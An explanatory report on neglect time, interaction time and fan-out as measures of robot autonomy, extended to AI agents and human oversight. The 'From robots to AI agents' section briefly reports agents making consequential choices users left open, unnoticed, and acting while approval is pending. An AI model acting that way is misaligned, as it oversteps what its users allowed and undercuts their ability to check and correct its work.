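# Neglect tolerance and interaction time as measures of AI agent autonomy

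## What do neglect tolerance and interaction time measure?

Neglect tolerance and interaction time measure a robot's autonomy in terms of a person's time. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it, and interaction time is how long somebody then needs to get it performing acceptably again. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed the two measures in the early 2000s, in the field of human-robot interaction, because they wanted robots that save human attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) called a robot that never needs a person an "interesting but ultimately marginal goal", since people want robots that do what they ask, when they ask it.

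In a simple case, one operator controls a robot in another building through an interface, software that shows the robot's camera picture and sensor readings and sends it commands. The robot also has some control of its own and might, for example, brake before a wall. *Human–Robot Interaction* (Sheridan, 2016) traces how such machines developed from devices for handling nuclear waste, which a person controlled continuously, to robots under supervisory control. Under supervisory control, the person occasionally gives the machine an instruction or a goal, and the machine carries it out by itself.

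The Brigham Young group came to the idea of neglect by studying communication delays, for which supervisory control was already the standard remedy. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) reported delays of around 45 minutes for operating a robot on Mars, 5 seconds for one on the moon, and half a second between their own laptop and robot. They observed that an operator who turns from robot A to robot B creates a similar delay for robot A, but voluntarily. A robot that can cope with a slow link should therefore also cope with an operator who is busy elsewhere.

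### A robot among trees and rocks

Olsen and Goodrich explain neglect with a toy world that contains a robot, a target, and scattered trees and rocks. The operator gives the robot a compass heading, which it follows until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. The robot also has an odometer, so the operator can have it pause after a set distance, for example at a point where it should turn. Effectiveness in this world is how fast the robot approaches the target.

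Suppose the operator sets a heading and turns to other work. In any single run the robot's effectiveness holds at full speed and then drops to nothing when the robot stops. When the drop comes is partly luck: the robot may drift to its left and catch a tree it should have passed, or a faulty odometer may halt it short of the bend. Averaging over many runs turns the cliff into a slope. If *v* is the robot's speed and *T* the time at which a run happens to end, the average effectiveness *t* seconds after the operator last attended is

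*E*(*t*) = *v* × P(*T* > *t*),

which is full speed multiplied by the share of runs still going. A plot of expected performance against the time since a person last attended is a neglect curve. Olsen and Goodrich assume that distances to an obstacle follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The curve then stays nearly level for a while, falls steeply around the average stopping time and flattens out near zero.

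They give no numbers for this world, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second and the distance to the first obstacle averages 60 metres, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. After 30 seconds, about 93% of runs are still going, so average effectiveness is 0.93 metres per second. It falls to 0.5 after 60 seconds and 0.07 after 90.

To read a neglect time from the curve, the operator has to choose a performance threshold, the lowest performance he will accept. The neglect time is the time at which the curve crosses that threshold. The same invented robot has a neglect time of about 43 seconds with a threshold of 0.8 metres per second, 27 seconds with 0.95, and a minute with 0.5. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) formally defines neglect time as the expected time for which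 a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold.

To measure the curve, Olsen and Goodrich treat the "expected" time as an average. They propose placing the robot at a random location with a random goal, timing how long its performance stays above the threshold, and averaging the results over many runs. In the invented world, this gives 60 seconds for any threshold below full speed, because each run goes straight from full speed to a standstill. Half of the runs have ended by then. An operator who wants four in five runs to still be going when he returns must come back at 43 seconds. Both figures are reasonable readings of "neglect time", so a published value is hard to interpret without knowing which one was computed.

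The neglect curve depends on the density of obstacles, the number per unit of area. Olsen and Goodrich point out that scaling their world up to thousands of trees and rocks over a larger area does not change the curve, provided the density stays the same. The robot has farther to travel, so the operator will have to return more times before it arrives, but each period of neglect lasts as long as before. Raising the density brings the first obstacle closer and shifts the whole curve to the left. If a denser wood halved all the distances in the invented example, the neglect time at a threshold of 0.8 would fall from 43 seconds to about 22.

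In the toy world, task complexity is density. Elsewhere it also includes sensor errors, other vehicles and rough ground, and it depends on the robot's abilities. Crandall and Goodrich note in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* that the same world can be very complex for one set of abilities and quite simple for another. If the compass robot could see well enough to steer round a tree, the same wood would be easier for it. The length of a job is therefore a poor guide to how long a robot can work on it alone, since a long job in open country may need fewer visits than a short one in a thicket.

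A long neglect time also doesn't guarantee a good robot. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of slowing a robot down. It takes longer to reach the first tree, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it covers no more ground. How clearly this shows in a measurement depends on the scale used for performance. On an absolute scale with a threshold of 0.8 metres per second, a robot at half speed would be below the threshold from the start, so its neglect time would be zero. Crandall and Goodrich, however, define performance as the work a robot does divided by its own capacity for work. For navigation, that capacity is the progress it would make at top speed along the best path. A robot with a lower top speed can therefore get the maximum score until it reaches the tree.

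Performance at a given moment can also look fine while the job is going badly. A robot may be moving toward its target at full speed but heading into a dead end. Olsen and Goodrich found that their users often noticed this and intervened before the robot registered a problem. They therefore suggest a second way to measure neglect time, which is to time real use from one instruction until performance drops below the threshold or the user gives a new instruction, whichever comes first. They consider this method the more accurate of the two, but the result also depends on the user's state of mind. People who distrust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens its measured neglect time even though the robot has not changed.

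### Bringing the robot back

When the neglect time runs out, somebody has to attend to the robot. Crandall and colleagues define interaction time as the expected time that a person must interact with a robot to bring it to peak performance. This includes the time the operator spends working out where the robot is and what has happened to it, deciding what it should do next, and turning that decision into commands. Crandall and Goodrich imagine an interface that describes the obstacles around the robot in text, so the operator must read the description and picture the surroundings before starting to plan. Such an interface lengthens interaction time even if the robot itself is no worse than any other.

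During the first part of a visit, while the operator is still finding his bearings, performance may go on falling. Crandall and colleagues call this the switching interval, and it means that the operator must turn back to the robot some time before performance reaches the threshold if he wants to keep it above the line. The threshold thus affects both times. A demanding threshold forces frequent visits. A lax one allows longer neglect, but the robot may then be in a worse state when the operator returns and need more time to recover. (The two times together also give estimates of the share of a person's attention one robot takes, and of how many robots one person can run.)

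Researchers define "neglect tolerance" differently. Olsen and Goodrich use it for the neglect time itself. Crandall and colleagues use it for neglect time and interaction time together, because both determine how an operator can fit the robot in among other tasks. Crandall and Goodrich had earlier used it more loosely, for the way expected performance changes under neglect. This report uses the looser meaning for convenience, so neglect tolerance is how well performance holds up when nobody attends to the agent, while neglect time and interaction time are durations.

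### Steep, flat and sloping curves

The 2001 paper by Goodrich and colleagues sketches three neglect curves, and later papers from the group repeat the sketch with small changes. One curve is for a robot that a person steers directly with a joystick. It starts high, because a human driver is good at the task, and then drops almost vertically. In *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003), 32 students drove simulated robots, and performance under joystick control went to zero for any neglect longer than about half a second. This happened because students took their hand off the joystick to use the mouse, and the robot stopped whenever nobody held the joystick. If the robot had been built to keep rolling in its last direction, its curve would have dropped later, but it would probably have hit things.

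The opposite case is full autonomy, a level line. The fully autonomous mode of the 2001 system could only wander about and map its surroundings, which it did equally well whether or not anybody watched. But the line was low, because the robot was of little use to an operator who wanted something other than a map. When the line is level, neglect time is unlimited if the threshold lies below the line and zero if it lies above, since the robot is then never good enough to leave alone. No real machine's performance stays level forever. Crandall and Goodrich describe "so-called" fully autonomous robots, which people program and leave to do a job, then frequently have to reprogram because something has failed.

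Most useful robots fall between the two. An operator can mark waypoints on a map, and the robot will perform well until it reaches the last one. Or he can tell it to turn left at the next intersection, which gives it enough to do until it gets there. Curves for robots like these start fairly high and slope down. Goodrich and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the designer's aim is to push the knee of the curve as far to the right as possible. They added a rule of thumb that more autonomous robots can handle a narrower range of tasks. Crandall and colleagues tied the lower level of the flat line to the state of the art at the time, so neither observation needs to be read as a law.

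Neglect time depends on more than the robot. In the joystick result, the half second had as much to do with where the students kept their hands as with anything on board the robot. Crandall and colleagues measure an "interaction scheme", meaning a robot's autonomy and the operator's interface taken together. They add that performance depends on the task and the complexity of the world, and they advise designers to take the measurements with operators as skilled as those who will use the system. A neglect time of 43 seconds applies only to the robot, interface, task and density of woods for which it was measured, and needs measuring again if any of these changes.

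### From robots to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code interpreter or a browser. The AI company Anthropic uses a similar definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, including through the coding agent Claude Code. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to find the cause of a bug. The agent reads files, edits some of them, runs the tests, and then stops to report back or ask a question. A turn is the stretch of work from the person's message to the agent's next stop. A check-in is any point at which a person looks at, approves, corrects or redirects the work.

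This is much like the compass robot, with the message corresponding to the heading and the check-in to the operator's return. Anthropic times turns in Claude Code from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. This is nearly the same as Olsen and Goodrich's second method, measurement from real use, and it has the same weakness, because a nervous user cuts turns short. It also lacks a performance threshold, so turn length doesn't distinguish a turn that ends long after the work has gone wrong from one that ends while all is well. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy and notes that a more capable model may finish the same work faster, which shortens the turn. This is the reverse of the problem with the slowed-down robot. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy seen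 in practice, much as Crandall and colleagues had tied their measurements to autonomy, interface and operator.

An AI agent may respond to an obstacle differently from the compass robot. The robot stops at the tree, so its failure is easy to see and does no further damage while it waits. An AI agent may find a way around the obstacle that the user would not have chosen. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a paper on the waits people face while an agent works, cites studies of AI-generated data charts in which models made consequential choices that users had left open, without the users noticing. An agent also may not stop when it asks for help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps acting while a request for approval is pending, a refusal may arrive after the action has already had other effects. Stopping everything also has a drawback, since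 one doubtful case can then hold up unrelated, low-risk work.

These differences affect both performance and the threshold, the two quantities that define a neglect time. An observer has to be able to track performance while the agent runs, and the threshold has to separate acceptable work from work that only looks acceptable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes what it borrows from industrial process control about human expertise as an analogy rather than a measured result. Neglect time is also only an analogy for AI agents until somebody measures it on them. It is an open question whether anyone can state a neglect time for an AI agent with a specified task, tools and threshold, and whether that figure would justify leaving the agent alone for that long.

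## How do the two times add up to a demand on human attention?

An operator with one robot works with it for the interaction time (IT), turns to something else for the neglect time (NT), and then comes back. A full cycle lasts IT + NT. Olsen and Goodrich define attention demand as the fraction of the operator's time that the robot takes:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

Whatever is left over is free time:

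free time = 1 − attention demand = NT / (IT + NT)

Suppose a robot has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds. The cycle lasts 80 seconds, so attention demand is 20/80 = 0.25 and free time is 0.75. In an hour the operator gets 45 minutes for other work, but in 45 one-minute pieces, which are fine for sorting mail but not much use for writing a report. Because attention demand is a ratio, it doesn't show how long the cycle is. A robot with a neglect time of 600 seconds and an interaction time of 200 seconds also has an attention demand of 0.25, but it leaves the operator alone for ten minutes at a stretch.

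A car's driver can hardly look away, so neglect time is close to zero and attention demand is close to its upper limit of 1. Crandall and colleagues also use attention demand to estimate workload, provided that time spent predicts workload. Time doesn't always predict workload, because driving through a crowded market is harder work than driving on an empty motorway, even though both take all of a driver's time.

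### How many robots fit into one neglect time?

The operator could spend his free time on more robots. In the example, he leaves robot A at second 20 and has to be back by second 80. Three visits of 20 seconds fit into that gap, so he can attend to robots B, C and D and return to A just as its neglect time runs out. That makes four robots, which is the fan-out:

fan-out = 1 + NT / IT = (IT + NT) / IT = 1 / attention demand

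NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the first one runs alone, and the added 1 is that first robot. If the ratio isn't a whole number, he has to round it down. With a fifth robot, each would wait 80 seconds between visits, 20 seconds longer than it can be left alone.

Crandall and colleagues present this number as an upper bound, and the example shows why. With four robots, the operator has no free time, so a single visit that overruns makes every other robot wait. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues compare such an operator to a server working through a queue of jobs, but the formula doesn't include time spent in the queue.

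It also assumes that the robots are identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent when no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Finally, it assumes that the operator deals with one robot at a time, which Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, call the sequencing style. They contrast it with a playbook style, in which the operator gives one high-level instruction to a whole group. One interaction then serves several robots, so dividing NT by the interaction time of a single robot no longer gives the right count.

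The most doubtful assumption is that interaction time stays the same as the team grows. Olsen and Goodrich expect it to rise, because an operator with more robots has to work out which one needs attention and recall what it was doing. If visits lengthened from 20 seconds with one robot to 30 seconds with four, fan-out would drop from four in the first calculation to 1 + 60/30 = 3, and the operator could no longer run all four robots. The job may also limit the number of useful robots to fewer than the operator could run. In Olsen and Goodrich's world of trees and rocks, a third robot is no help on a map with two targets, even if the operator has attention to spare.

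### Teams of different robots

One check on a team of different kinds of robots is to add up their attention demands. If the total is more than 1, the operator would need more than an hour of attention per hour. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) counts a combination of robots as legal only if its attention demands sum to no more than 1.

By 2005 the group had a stricter test. Crandall and colleagues asked whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to interact with the rest of the team. For every robot *i*,

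NT*ᵢ* ≥ the sum of IT*ⱼ* over all the other robots *j*.

For *n* identical robots this becomes NT ≥ (*n* − 1) × IT, which rearranges to *n* ≤ 1 + NT/IT, the fan-out formula again. Mixed teams are where the two rules part. Here is an invented team of three, with times in seconds:

| Robot | Neglect time | Interaction time | Attention demand | Time the other two need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 0.25 | 20 |
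| B | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | 30 |
| C | 15 | 10 | 0.40 | 30 |

The attention demands sum to 0.90, so the team passes the 2003 rule with a tenth of the operator's time to spare. But C can wait only 15 seconds, and visits to the other two take 30 seconds in total. Changing the order of visits doesn't help, because a single visit to A takes 20 seconds, and C drops below its threshold before that visit ends. The operator would have to interrupt the visit to A, but the formulas assume that each visit is completed without a break.

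The sum doesn't reflect this because each attention demand is a ratio. A and B both have a demand of 0.25, but A keeps C waiting longer. If the operator gives up A, C waits 10 seconds while he attends to B, and the remaining pair is feasible. If he gives up B instead, C waits 20 seconds while he attends to A, and the remaining pair is still not feasible.

Any team that passes the stricter test also passes the sum test. Adding robot *i*'s interaction time to both sides of the stricter test's condition gives IT*ᵢ* + NT*ᵢ* ≥ *S*, where *S* is the team's total interaction time. Robot *i*'s attention demand is therefore at most IT*ᵢ*/*S*. These fractions add up to 1 across the team, so the total demand is at most 1.

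The stricter test can fail a team that one operator could handle, because it in effect assumes that the operator visits each robot once per round. Suppose two robots each have a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10, and a third, F, has times of 15 and 4. F fails the test because the other two need 20 seconds in total, which is longer than its neglect time. But the operator can visit F after each of the others, so that it never waits more than 10 seconds. Visiting each robot only as often as it needs takes about half of the operator's attention. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a workable schedule exists, if the times are reliable, but after a failure the timetable needs a closer look.

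How much a failure matters depends on what a robot does while it waits. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, imagine one operator in charge of three vehicles that drive themselves through a city except at traffic circles, where he must take over. If the vehicles can pull over, each one can stop before a circle until he is free. If they have to keep moving with the surrounding traffic, two of them may enter circles at the same moment, however carefully he spaced them at the start. Nickerson and Skiena conclude that in that case he should send them through the city one at a time. His fan-out is then 1, even if the circles make up only a small part of the route and the average attention demand is low.

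### Able to act and trusted to act

The formulas so far treat the time between visits as free time for the operator. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, noticed that this is often false. They describe an operator who has sent a robot down a straight leg but doesn't trust its odometer, so he watches to make sure it stops before the bend. The robot is working on its own the whole time, but it still takes up the operator's attention.

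Olsen and Wood separate activity time from neglect time. Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, until it stops, finishes or receives a new command. It depends on what the robot can do, while neglect time also depends on whether someone can trust the robot to do it unwatched.

Counting time spent watching a robot as neglect time can badly inflate fan-out. Suppose the operator takes 10 seconds to set a heading while the robot stands still, and then watches it drive for 50 seconds. The operator is busy for the full minute and couldn't run a second robot. But someone who timed only the operator's hands on the controls, and counted the other 50 seconds as neglect time, would compute a fan-out of 1 + 50/10 = 6.

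Olsen and Wood preferred activity time after trying to measure neglect time directly. When they timed simulated robots from random starting points, the results were much longer than the time users actually left the robots alone. Users stepped in early at dead ends, as Olsen and Goodrich had also found, and often set nearby goals because they didn't trust a robot to solve small problems by itself. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with the user's attention to it. Activity time was easier to measure because they only needed to log when a user sent a command and when the robot stopped or received another.

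This is nearly the same procedure that Olsen and Goodrich proposed a year earlier as a second way to measure neglect time. The later name is better, because a log of commands doesn't show whether the user is watching or has left the room. The turns that Anthropic times in Claude Code have the same limitation. A twenty-minute turn is twenty minutes of activity, but the programmer may have spent all of it reading the output as it appeared.

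The two quantities are linked by the overlap, *O*, which is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working:

activity time = *O* × IT + NT

Olsen and Wood then define fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time, which equals *O* + NT/IT. A car is moving nearly all the time its driver is steering, so *O* is about 1, neglect time is close to zero, and fan-out is about 1. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up, so *O* is 0, but it may run for months after a day of setup.

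This agrees with the earlier formula, 1 + NT/IT, only when *O* is 1. For the robot with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20, the earlier formula gives 4. If the robot stands still during each visit, the newer one gives 3. Both are correct, because the earlier formula counts the robots in rotation and the newer one counts how many are working at any moment, on average. Each of the four robots works for 60 seconds of every 80, so the average is three. The newer formula can give a value below 1, which means the operator cannot keep even one robot working all the time.

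Nickerson and Skiena take the distinction further with vehicles that can drive a whole route unaided, including its tunnels, so activity time covers the entire trip. A dispatcher may still not want all the vehicles in a tunnel at once, because the radio doesn't work there and he couldn't find out about an accident or respond to it. Nickerson and Skiena point out that Olsen and Wood explicitly left safety out of their analysis. Olsen and Wood simulated robots that never crashed, and acknowledged that users would trust real robots less.

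### Working backwards to interaction effort

Interaction time is the hardest of these quantities to observe because much of it is spent thinking. Olsen and Goodrich say that without "mind probe" technology, nobody can tell whether a user is daydreaming or concentrating on a robot. They therefore use interaction effort in their formulas, a unitless measure meant to include thinking, and infer it from things that are easier to observe.

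One route goes through free time. Rearranging the definition gives

IT = NT × (1 − free time) / free time

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and free time of 0.75, this gives the 20 seconds of the original example. Free time is also hard to observe, so Olsen and Goodrich propose giving the operator a secondary task and using his performance on it as a substitute. In their toy world, he might count bullfinches in the trees while guiding the robot. In other settings, he could do mental arithmetic, classify objects or answer email.

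The other route goes through fan-out:

IT = NT / (fan-out − 1)

They suggest measuring fan-out by adding robots until the team's results stop improving, or by giving the operator more robots than he can use and counting, at regular intervals, how many perform above the threshold.

Both routes would give 20 seconds with perfect measurements, but they may give different results with realistic ones. Suppose the operator solves 50 sums in ten minutes without a robot and 30 with one. Taking 30/50 = 0.6 as the fraction of his time that is free gives an interaction effort of 60 × 0.4/0.6 = 40 seconds. If the experimenter instead counts working robots, with the same operator, interface and type of robot, and each robot stands still while the operator attends to it, the count is 3, for the reason given above, and the formula gives 60/(3 − 1) = 30 seconds.

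Olsen and Goodrich warn that the estimates are "not directly comparable" because the underlying measures differ in character. An arithmetic score reflects how well a person switches between sums and steering, while a count of working robots reflects both how well the person manages many robots and whether the job has room for that many. Olsen and Wood's version divides activity time by the number of working robots, which removes the error in the second calculation and gives 60/3 = 20. They don't claim the result is an exact time, because a large fleet adds its own mental load.

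The estimates are still useful for comparing two interfaces on the same robot by the same method. If people solve more sums with interface B than with interface A, and the robot does its job equally well, B probably takes less effort. But none of these methods provides the scale needed to say that B takes half the effort.

### Why a long neglect time proves little

Attention demand and fan-out depend only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. A longer neglect time therefore lowers attention demand and raises fan-out unless interaction time grows by at least the same factor. Neither measures how much work the robot gets done.

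Slowing the robot down takes advantage of the second gap. Halving the speed of the robot in the example raises its neglect time from 60 seconds to 120. If visits still take 20 seconds, attention demand falls from 0.25 to 0.14 and fan-out rises from 4 to 7. But seven robots at half speed cover no more ground than three and a half at full speed, and the three extra robots add to the cost.

Olsen and Wood produced this effect in one of a series of competitions in simulated mazes, where they varied the speed of the robots and counted how many were moving on average. The simplest robots, which stopped at any obstacle, had a fan-out of 2.54 at a speed of 3 (in the simulation's units), 1.21 at a speed of 6 and 0.89 at a speed of 9. Fan-out multiplied by speed, a rough measure of the ground the team covered per unit of time, was about 7 to 8 at all three speeds. So the slowest robots had almost three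 times the fan-out of the fastest but covered about the same amount of ground as a team.

For robots that could bounce off obstacles, fan-out fell from 4.44 at a speed of 3 to 1.62 at a speed of 15, while fan-out multiplied by speed rose from about 13 to 24. Anyone who chose between these teams by fan-out alone would have picked the one that covered ground about half as fast. Olsen and Goodrich note, however, that a slow robot might be very effective if the job were to study the trees and rocks along the way.

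A robot with a longer neglect time is more autonomous by that measure, but it can still demand more of its operator's attention if it takes much longer to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts a description of the world and of the desired behaviour in predicate logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their relations. Such a robot might reason through a long job without help, but somebody would have to write the logic. If neglect time rose fivefold, from 60 seconds to 300, and interaction time rose tenfold, from 20 seconds to 200, attention demand would rise from 0.25 to 0.40 and fan-out would fall from 4 to 2.5.

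Their other example is one many roboticists have experienced. A robot runs by itself for a good while, but each improvement in its performance takes long re-engineering and reprogramming. Olsen and Goodrich count that work as interaction. If a 40-hour week of programming yields 10 hours of unattended running, attention demand is 40/50 = 0.8, about what one would expect of a machine that needs constant supervision. Leaving out the programmer's hours makes the same robot appear to need almost no attention, so the measure depends heavily on whose time is counted.

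In earlier work on robot autonomy, Goodrich and colleagues found that moving to a higher level of autonomy generally lets the operator neglect a robot for longer, but may lower the achievable performance and require longer interactions. To show these effects together, Crandall and colleagues plot attention demand against the robot's average performance over a whole cycle of neglect and interaction. Each choice of performance threshold gives one point, so a combination of robot and interface appears as a series of points. If one of two combinations performs better and demands less attention at every level of task complexity, it is the better choice. When neither is better on both measures, the designer has to decide how much performance a minute of the operator's attention is worth.

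## How well did the metrics work on real and simulated robots?

To measure a neglect curve, an experimenter needs people to leave a robot alone for a known length of time. People who choose when to return come back early if the robot worries them and late if they are busy, so Crandall and colleagues used software to set the neglect time in their 2005 experiments. The operator could work with a robot for as long as he liked, and he clicked a button when he had finished. The software then locked him out of that robot for a random length of time. During the lockout, he drove a second robot or, if he was locked out of both, did two-digit sums in the part of the screen that normally showed sensor readings.

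The software recorded how the robot's performance declined while the operator was away and how it recovered after the operator returned. Averaging many recordings of the decline gives the neglect curve, and the recordings of the recovery give the interaction time.

Without a secondary task, the operator could plan his next command during the lockout, and his return would then look quicker than it would be in real work. After several subtractions, he first has to reorient himself. A harder secondary task might lengthen the recovery further, but Crandall and colleagues left that question to other research.

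### Three ways to steer a simulated robot

For the simulator study, Crandall and colleagues recruited 40 computer science and engineering undergraduates who had never driven the robots. The researchers compared three control schemes. In the joystick scheme, the robot went where the operator steered it while avoiding obstacles. In the point-to-point scheme, the operator told the robot what to do at the next intersection, such as turn left. In the scripted scheme, the operator set a series of waypoints and the robot tried to reach them in order.

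Each student used two of the schemes over three ten-minute sessions. Of the 120 sessions, 15 used the joystick, 48 used point-to-point and 57 used the scripted scheme. Neglect affects the three schemes at different speeds, so lockouts lasted 10 seconds for the joystick, 5 to 30 seconds for point-to-point and 10 to 60 seconds for the scripted scheme. The 20 test mazes varied in branching and clutter. The software rated the complexity of the robot's surroundings from 0 to 1 using the robot's sensor readings.

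Crandall and colleagues scored a robot's performance relative to its own capacity. The simulated robots had a top speed of 30 inches per second, so a robot that got 15 inches closer to its goal in one second scored 0.5, and one that drove away from its goal scored below zero.

At a complexity of 0.35, which the paper describes as typical, a scripted robot still performed at about 40% of its capacity after 30 seconds alone, while joystick and point-to-point robots had dropped to zero or close to it. Joystick robots recovered fastest. Point-to-point robots took longer to reach about the same peak, and scripted robots peaked lower. The paper warns that this lower peak makes the scripted scheme look worse than it was, because the recovery curves assume that the operator leaves when the robot reaches its peak. That assumption was false for the scripted scheme, probably because the operator spends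 the visit placing waypoints and the robot does most of its driving after he leaves.

Crandall and colleagues asked how much attention each scheme needed to keep a robot's average performance at about 0.30. The joystick needed almost constant attention, and the point-to-point scheme needed much more than the scripted one. This standard is low, since the robot achieves less than a third of what it could on a perfect run. The ranking would have to change if the standard were above the scripted robots' peak.

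### A physical robot in a condemned building

The same group repeated the procedure with a real robot, a Pioneer II with a camera, a laser range-finder and sonar, in a condemned building. They added boxes for clutter and set up a simple course and a more complex one. Eight college students took part, and this time the secondary task was Tetris. The group left out the joystick and compared only the point-to-point and scripted schemes.

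The scripted scheme was clearly better in the simulator. With real robots in the building, the point-to-point scheme reached higher performance than the scripted one, but its performance decayed much faster when nobody attended to the robots. The choice between them therefore depended on how valuable the operator's attention was.

Crandall and colleagues trace most of the change to localisation, the robot's estimate of its own position. The simulated robots always had an accurate position, but the real one did not, so a waypoint that an operator placed in the middle of a corridor on the map might end up somewhere else in the robot's frame of reference. A scripted robot relies on its map for every leg of the trip, whereas a robot told to "turn left at the next intersection" only has to recognise the intersection. The two studies also used different kinds of operators, since the students in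 the building had driven the robot before and the 40 novices had not. Still, a modest localisation error was apparently enough to change the ranking of these two schemes, which was based on 105 simulator sessions.

### Predicting teams from single robots

The measurements would be more useful if they could predict how a team performs before anyone builds it. To test this, Crandall and colleagues first measured the curves with 13 volunteers, who each spent six five-minute sessions guiding simulated robots to goals in unexplored mazes. The volunteers used the point-to-point scheme and a more automated one called region of interest, in which the operator picks an area and the robot plans its own waypoints for exploring it. The researchers then predicted how long teams of three robots would need to collect nine goals, and 24 other people operated those teams.

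The prediction starts from one robot's average performance over a full cycle of neglect and interaction:

average performance = (IT × performance during visits + NT × performance during neglect) / (IT + NT)

The robot from the earlier examples has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds. If its performance averages 0.5 during visits and 0.7 while alone, its overall average is (20 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.7)/80 = 0.65, and three such robots should together achieve 1.95. The team is feasible because the other two robots need 40 seconds of interaction, which is less than the 60 seconds of neglect time. For each mix of schemes, the method tries different performance thresholds and keeps the feasible combination with the highest total.

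In simple mazes the predicted and measured times agreed closely. In more complex ones, people finished much faster than predicted with two of the four mixes, the team of three point-to-point robots and the team that included two. They had more work than they could handle, so they stopped visiting every robot in turn. They spread the robots over different parts of the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored any robot with no goal nearby.

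This strategy was possible because any robot could collect any goal, which broke the formula's requirement that the robots be independent. The 13 people who supplied the curves couldn't have used it, since each of their robots had its own goal. Where the prediction failed, the method also calculated that two robots would do as well as three. It therefore correctly indicated that the operator was overloaded, but it couldn't represent how a sensible person responds to overload.

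The teams' predicted ranking by speed almost matched their measured ranking. A designer could therefore have used the method to choose a team, but not to promise a completion time in a complex maze.

### Counting the robots that are working

Olsen and Wood had a harder problem in 2004 because they wanted to test the fan-out equation itself. They derived interaction effort from the equation, as activity time divided by the number of working robots, so it couldn't also be independent evidence for the equation. Instead, they reasoned that if effort depends on the interface, people who use one interface with both clever and stupid robots should show the same effort with each.

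Operators controlled three types of simulated robot in the same way, by dragging a goal marker across a maze. A simple robot drove straight at the marker and stopped at any obstacle. A bouncing robot deflected off obstacles but could get stuck in dead ends. A planning robot detected everything within a certain radius and planned a route around obstacles. In each race, eight people competed for prizes on identical workstations. Each had 18 robots available, more than anyone could use, and had to touch 10 targets. Obstacles filled 35% of the maze in one competition and 22% in another.

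| Robot | Obstacles | Working robots (fan-out) | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

In the denser mazes, fan-out was 3.5 times as high for the planning robots as for the simple ones, while effort stayed within about 10%. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in effort between robot types in either competition, as the equation requires. Sparser mazes also raised activity time and fan-out for every robot type, as Olsen and Wood had predicted.

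A third competition tested a worse interface by repeating the first on a lower-resolution display, so that people had to scroll to see the whole maze. Effort rose by 46% for the simple robots, 25% for the bouncing ones and 26% for the planning ones. A measure of interface quality should show a rise in effort when the interface gets worse. But effort for the bouncing robots had also risen by 22%, from 2.77 to 3.38, when only the density of obstacles changed. With eight people per competition, it is therefore hard to tell whether a difference of about 25% comes from the interface or the mazes.

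The competition that varied the robots' speed revealed a more systematic error. As the bouncing robots got faster and fewer of them were working at once, the estimated effort per robot fell from 3.51 for the slowest robots to 2.53 for the fastest, although the interface had not changed. Olsen and Wood attribute this to less monitoring and less switching between robots, which fits the earlier expectation that interactions take longer in larger teams.

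Fan-out also depended on the task and the participants. In early trials all the robots started in one corner of the maze, and fan-out was low because only a few could reach the unexplored edge at a time. Spreading them around the perimeter solved this but made the task less realistic. Some paid volunteers tested one at a time did not try very hard. Olsen and Wood got higher and more uniform fan-outs once they introduced races and prizes, so their published figures come from people who were trying to win.

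Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, later showed that the number of robots each person uses can change considerably even when the robots stay the same. They had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, some alone and some in pairs. With six robots available, people who worked alone kept 3.47 in use, and people in pairs kept 2.19 each. The paper concludes that lower fan-out doesn't always mean lower performance, since the number of bombs found per person did not differ significantly. But that number fell from 5 to 3.56, and a sample this small could easily miss a real decline. The extra person also had little to do, since there were only five buildings to search.

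### Time spent waiting for the operator

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns up at the moment a robot's neglect time runs out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied what happens when he doesn't. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) They distinguish three kinds of waiting. A vehicle waits in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs him, which they call a loss of situation awareness. And it waits during the interaction itself, while he thinks about what to do. The thinking already belongs to interaction time, so they add only the other two:

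fan-out = 1 + NT / (IT + WT)

where WT, the wait time, is the total of time in queues and time unnoticed. If the robot with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 also waits 10 seconds for each visit, its fan-out drops from 4 to 1 + 60/30 = 3.

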